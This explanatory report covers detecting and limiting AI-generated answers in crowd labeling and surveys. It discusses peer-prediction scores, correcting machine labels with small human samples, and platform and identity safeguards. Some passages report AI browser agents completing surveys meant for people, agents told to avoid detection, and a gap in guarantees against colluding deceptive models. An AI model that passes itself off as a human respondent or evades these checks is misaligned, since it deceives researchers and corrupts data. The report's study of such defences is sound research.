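Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether each of 1,000 comments is offensive. The requester's model labels 500 of them offensive and 500 not offensive. Among the 500 labeled offensive, Ana and Ben both say yes to 50%, both say no to 30% and disagree on 20%. Each says yes to 60% of this group. Their answers to the same comment match 80% of the time, and their answers to different comments in the group match 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, a difference of 0.28.

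Among the 500 "no" comments, both say yes to 15%, both say no to 75%, and they disagree on 10%. Their answers match 90% of the time on the same comment and 68% of the time on different comments, a difference of 0.22. The groups are the same size, so Ana and Ben each score 0.25.

Now suppose Cal enters the model's answer every time. In the yes group, Cal always says yes. Ben says yes to 60% of those comments, so they agree 60% of the time, whether on the same comment or on different ones. The difference is zero, and it is also zero in the no group. If Cal's peer also copies the model, they agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, and the difference is again zero.

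| Pair | Score without grouping | Score with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Two attentive workers | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| A copier and an attentive worker | 0.20 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 0.50 | 0 |

Without grouping, copiers paired with each other would outscore Ana and Ben. Grouping removes this advantage because, within a group, everyone already knows the model's answer and only agreement beyond it counts.

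The average score also shows how much human information remains in the whole dataset. If 30% of workers were copiers like Cal, the average would fall from 0.25 to about 0.12, because attentive workers also score zero whenever their peer is a copier. To interpret the drop, the requester would need to know roughly what attentive workers score on that task.

### How well the score finds copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on existing human labels. One dataset had 3,459 social media comments that workers had marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. Another had 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each judged by two ordinary workers and two experts. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters who copied a model, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. Each type made up between 0% and 20% of the crowd.

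They measured success by the *area under the curve* (AUC), here the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. When the copiers used GPT-4 on the preference comparisons, the new method's AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four other methods. Its AUC was at least 0.77 in nine tenths of the crowds, while each of the other methods fell to 0.45 or below in its worst tenth.

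But this advantage on preference data did not extend to the other four models.

| Model the cheaters copied | Dawid–Skene | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Dawid–Skene probably did well against the weaker models because those models' labels differed from people's, which made copiers look unreliable. GPT-4's labels were harder to distinguish from people's. Before grouping, they had more in common with an expert's labels than two experts' labels had with each other. Today's models are stronger than GPT-4, so the top row may be the best guide to current copying, but nobody has confirmed this by repeating the test with newer models.

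On the comment labels, the new method usually came first, but with GPT-4 copiers it beat the best alternative by only 0.01 or 0.02. All the cheaters were simulated. Some of the "original" workers may have been careless or used AI themselves, which would make any method look worse than it is.

In most tests, the score outperformed ordinary correlated agreement even when the requester had machine labels for only half of the questions. A requester who doesn't know which model the workers use can calculate the score separately for several candidate models and keep each worker's lowest result, because a worker who copies a model's answers should do badly with at least one of them.

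### When the assumptions fail

The method's strongest guarantee covers any form of cheating, but it assumes that once the requester's machine label is known, a copier's label adds almost no information about the truth and two copiers' labels are nearly independent of each other. Neither assumption held in the data, even when everyone used the same model.

A model's answers vary when people ask it the same question repeatedly, and they vary more on some questions than on others. Suppose the requester's model said yes to a group of comments. If asked again, it would always say yes to 80% of them and would answer yes or no with equal probability on the rest. Two copiers who ask it again agree on 90% of these comments, while one copier's answer on one comment matches the other's answer on a different comment 82% of the time. They score the difference, 0.08, in this group without having read anything,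 because both copiers' answers depend on which comments the model is unsure about.

A weaker guarantee covers workers who answer some questions honestly and copy or guess on the others. It requires only that, after grouping, two people's answers have more in common than two copiers' answers do, and more than a copier's and a person's do. This generally held when the requester used the same model as the copiers. The one exception was GPT-4 on the preference data, where two copiers had about 14% more in common than two people. The method still separated workers from copiers there, probably because at most a fifth of the crowd was copying GPT-4 and a copier's peer was usually a person.

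A worker who blends their own judgment with a chatbot's is harder to deal with. Suppose that, answering honestly, Ana and Ben would both say no to 20% of a group of questions and yes to 70%, while Ana would say yes and Ben no to the other 10%. Their honest answers would score 0.28. Now suppose each says no only when both they and their chatbot would say no. If the chatbot says no to the 20% and yes to the disputed 10%, Ben switches to yes on the disputed questions and they agree on everything. Their score rises to 0.32, even though Ben's answers now contain less of his own opinion.

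Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies unrealistic because the worker has to do all the work and also consult the chatbot. That is a reasonable assumption about workers who want to avoid effort. But an honest worker who checks a chatbot on difficult questions does something similar, and taking AI advice is common.

A low score doesn't prove that someone copied. On an easy task where careful people and the model always agree, everyone scores zero. People with unusual opinions also score poorly, because only what they have in common with their peers raises their score. Researchers running an opinion survey often want the personal part of an answer that Chew and colleagues describe, so removing low scorers could remove minority opinions. A misconception that people share but the model lacks can also raise scores. The method suits tasks where people have knowledge that the model lacks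 and broadly agree about it.

Peer prediction has a similar gap when the participants are AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses the method to evaluate and train language models, but its main theorems cover a model that deceives alone, not several that collude.

### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

A project that needs only an overall figure, such as the percentage of comments that people find hateful, doesn't have to identify the copiers. It can use many cheap labels and correct them with a small set of trusted ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach into a general method with confidence intervals. For an average, the estimate is

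estimate = average machine label on the large set − average of (machine label − human label) on the checked set

This is the same correction that Dorner and colleagues analysed for AI judges. Its 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(D/n + M/N)

Here n is the number of checked items and N is the number of items in the large set. D is the variance of the difference between machine and human labels, and M is the variance of the machine labels.

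Suppose a model labels 20,000 comments and marks 30% of them as hateful. People then label 500 more comments drawn at random from the same source, and the model labels those too. It wrongly labels 40 of the 500 as hateful and misses 10 that people labeled hateful, so it overestimates the hateful share by 30 in 500, or 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 24%.

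| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels alone | 30.0% | ±0.6 points |
| 500 human labels alone | 24.4% | ±3.8 points |
| Machine labels corrected with 500 human labels | 24.0% | ±2.8 points |

The machine labels alone give a very precise but wrong estimate. Correcting them makes the 500 human labels as useful as about 900 would be alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many trusted labels to collect. In this example, a margin of error of two points would require about 1,030 human labels with the model's help and 1,770 without it.

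A poor model can widen the margin, though it doesn't bias the result. If the model's labels were coin tosses, the margin would be 5.8 points, wider than if the model were ignored. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the machine labels. A weight of zero ignores them and a weight of one gives the original method. In the hateful-comment example, the best weight is about 0.69, which reduces the margin to 2.5 points.

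*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds only if the model makes its predictions independently of the data in the analysis. A model that had trained on the 500 human labels would make fewer mistakes on them than on other comments, so the correction would be too small. In the basic version, the checked items must also be a random sample from the same source. If people check only the comments that look suspicious, the model's error rate on those comments is a poor estimate of its error rate on the rest.

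The unchecked labels don't have to come from a known model. The formula for an average is a version of one that survey statisticians already used, and it would work equally well on crowd labels from an unknown mixture of people and chatbots. The checked labels, however, must be genuine and come from the population being studied. If the target is what a city's residents think, they have to come from residents. If some of those residents copy a model that also produced unchecked labels, the correction misses part of that model's error, as it did with the contaminated labels for AI judges.

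The method corrects averages, medians and statistical relationships, but it doesn't show which of the 20,000 labels are wrong, so a developer who trains a reward model on them would still be training on the errors.

### Recording a judgment before showing an AI's answer

A project that plans to show workers an AI suggestion can also protect human judgments during collection by asking for each worker's own answer first and recording any revision separately. Suppose a worker prefers the first of two chatbot answers, sees that an AI prefers the second and switches. The worker's original choice still counts towards a measure of human preference, but the revised one may be more useful if the question is factual. The number of switches shows how strongly the AI influenced the workers.

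The main argument for having people answer first is that seeing the AI's answers can influence theirs. The *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a course for survey researchers, warns that filling in AI labels beforehand can make people defer to them. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, majorities accepted about twice as many of GPT-4's themes when they could see them. The tiebreaker method of Berger and colleagues also depends on people answering before they see the AI's verdict.

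Asking twice takes longer, and it controls only the suggestions the project displays. A worker can still open a chatbot in another window before giving the first answer, which is meant to be independent.

### Asking people not to use AI, and making it harder

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested requests and technical barriers against AI use with 250 people in July and August 2025. Participants answered questions about drones and privacy, several of which required written answers. The five-minute version paid $1.25. The researchers suspected AI use if a participant copied text from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per written question, or admitted using AI.

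| Platform and version | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, standard | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, twice as long | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| MTurk, standard | 49 | 83.7% |
| MTurk, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

In the request, the researchers explained that they needed "real opinions of real people" and asked participants to agree to answer without AI. Suspected AI use fell from four people to none, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even with no cases among 50 people, the true rate could be almost 6%. In the larger experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, requests and technical barriers reduced estimated use but did not eliminate it. A request is still worth including because it takes almost no effort.

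Disabling copy and paste on MTurk appeared to reduce AI use a lot, although the researchers had to estimate it differently because their usual test relied on pasting. But with the ban, 29.4% of participants gave answers that were unrelated to the question or just said "yes" or "no", and 13.7% left no record of their typing, which suggests that they had altered or switched off the page's code. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copy and paste enabled because data quality was worse with the ban, though they suspect that a ban would work better on other platforms.

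The researchers also compared suspected AI users' answers with everyone else's. Suspected users were more comfortable with drones filming private spaces and less likely to support strict rules on data. They got a multiple-choice comprehension question right 67% of the time, compared with 91% for others, even though chatbots answer it easily. The researchers think some of them used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

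These differences may have little to do with AI. By my count from the percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from MTurk, while 145 of the 153 other participants came from Prolific. The comparison is therefore largely between the two platforms, which attract different people. On MTurk, 41% of participants in the standard version also had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that some were working together.

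In February 2026, the researchers ran browser agents from three companies through the survey 270 times. Gemini refused every time. Claude's agent completed 17 of 30 standard surveys, and Perplexity's completed 21. When the survey asked people not to use AI, Claude's agent completed none of 30 and Perplexity's completed 7. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish. Across all versions, Claude's agent reported using AI in 34 of the 35 surveys it completed, and Perplexity's in 27 of 28.

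A written request may therefore stop a commercial agent more reliably than it stops a person. But this protection depends on how the company trained its agent, and someone who wants to cheat can choose a different agent. The copy-and-paste ban blocked Perplexity's agent, which pasted in its answers, but Claude's agent still completed 18 of 30 surveys.

### Limits on how much one person can contribute

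Agents are most profitable when one account can answer surveys all day. Many survey companies make this possible by sending respondents straight from one survey to the next or buying answers through marketplaces. Verasight's *A Simple, but Crucial, Strategy* (2026) recommends limiting how many surveys each person can take, which Westwood also supports. Earning $300 a week from surveys that pay $1 takes only one account if there is no limit, but 100 accounts if each can take three surveys a week.

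Verasight sells surveys and has always used such limits, so it has an interest in recommending them. It reports that two outside studies found almost no AI agents among its respondents. But in the audit by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, Verasight's respondents failed detection tests more often than people tested in person.

Limits are less useful against someone who wants to change a result, because the 17 false respondents who could reverse the lead in a poll of 1,600 would each need to take only one survey. Limits also require a company to recruit more people, and honest respondents earn less. But people who take fewer surveys are probably less tired and less familiar with the questions, so their answers may improve even if no agents are present.

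### Proving that a person exists

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. A company might compare an official document with a photograph of its holder. A *personhood check* aims to establish only that each account belongs to a different real person, ideally without revealing who that person is. Either kind would make the attack on the poll harder, because 17 false respondents would need 17 identities. Banned users would also find it harder to return with a new account.

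But these checks can show only that a person exists, not that the person made the judgment. Someone can pass the check and then have an agent complete surveys, or rent the verified account to somebody else. Rilla and colleagues point out that Prolific advertised "100% human, ID-checked participants" while participants reported routinely using language models. Both can be true, because an ID check confirms who a participant is but not how they produce their answers.

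Repeating the identity check during a survey would confirm that the account holder is at the computer, but it would not show what is on their other screen. Prolific's agent detector looks for software, so it may miss a person who reads a chatbot's verdict and clicks the same answer. The most direct evidence comes from watching someone work, in person or through a screen recording.

Limiting each person to one vote is still valuable in an election or a public consultation because it prevents one company or campaign from casting thousands. But thousands of real voters can ask the same chatbot how to vote, and this limit doesn't prevent that.

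### Privacy, inclusion and budget

Most of these protections require people to give up information. Xu and Malkin recorded participants' internet addresses, typing and mouse movements with their consent, but acknowledge that collecting unnecessary data can raise privacy concerns. They describe screen recording as a last resort. Collecting identity documents adds the risk that a leak could connect a named person with their views on politics or health.

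Some checks also exclude honest people. People without suitable documents can't pass an identity check. Those who dictate their answers, or who write in another program because English is their second language, may look like chatbot users. Suppose 5% of 1,000 respondents use agents. If the checks catch all 50 of them but also flag 2.4% of honest people, the rate Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found among those they tested in person, then 23 of the 73 respondents excluded would be honest, almost a third.

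A sample made up entirely of real people can still misrepresent a population. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found that a Prolific sample closely matched the US census on age and sex but differed substantially from a nationally representative sample in its attitudes to AI. They don't attribute this difference to identity checks, but it shows that verifying participants doesn't replace careful sampling.

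A project can spend less by protecting only a small sample of its human labels. If people take one minute per comment and earn $15 an hour, labeling 20,000 comments would cost $5,000. The project could instead pay $60 an hour for supervised labeling of 500 comments, which would cost $500, and have a model label the rest for less than a cent each. The supervised labels could then be used to correct the overall figure. This wouldn't be enough if the project needed a human opinion on every comment.

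Strict supervision can also distort the survey results it is meant to protect. Suppose 40% of the public wants strict rules on data collection, and a survey about them requires screen recording. If half of the supporters and a tenth of everyone else refuse to take part, only 27% of respondents will support strict rules. Without the recording, the result would have been 36% even if agents made up 10% of respondents and all opposed strict rules.
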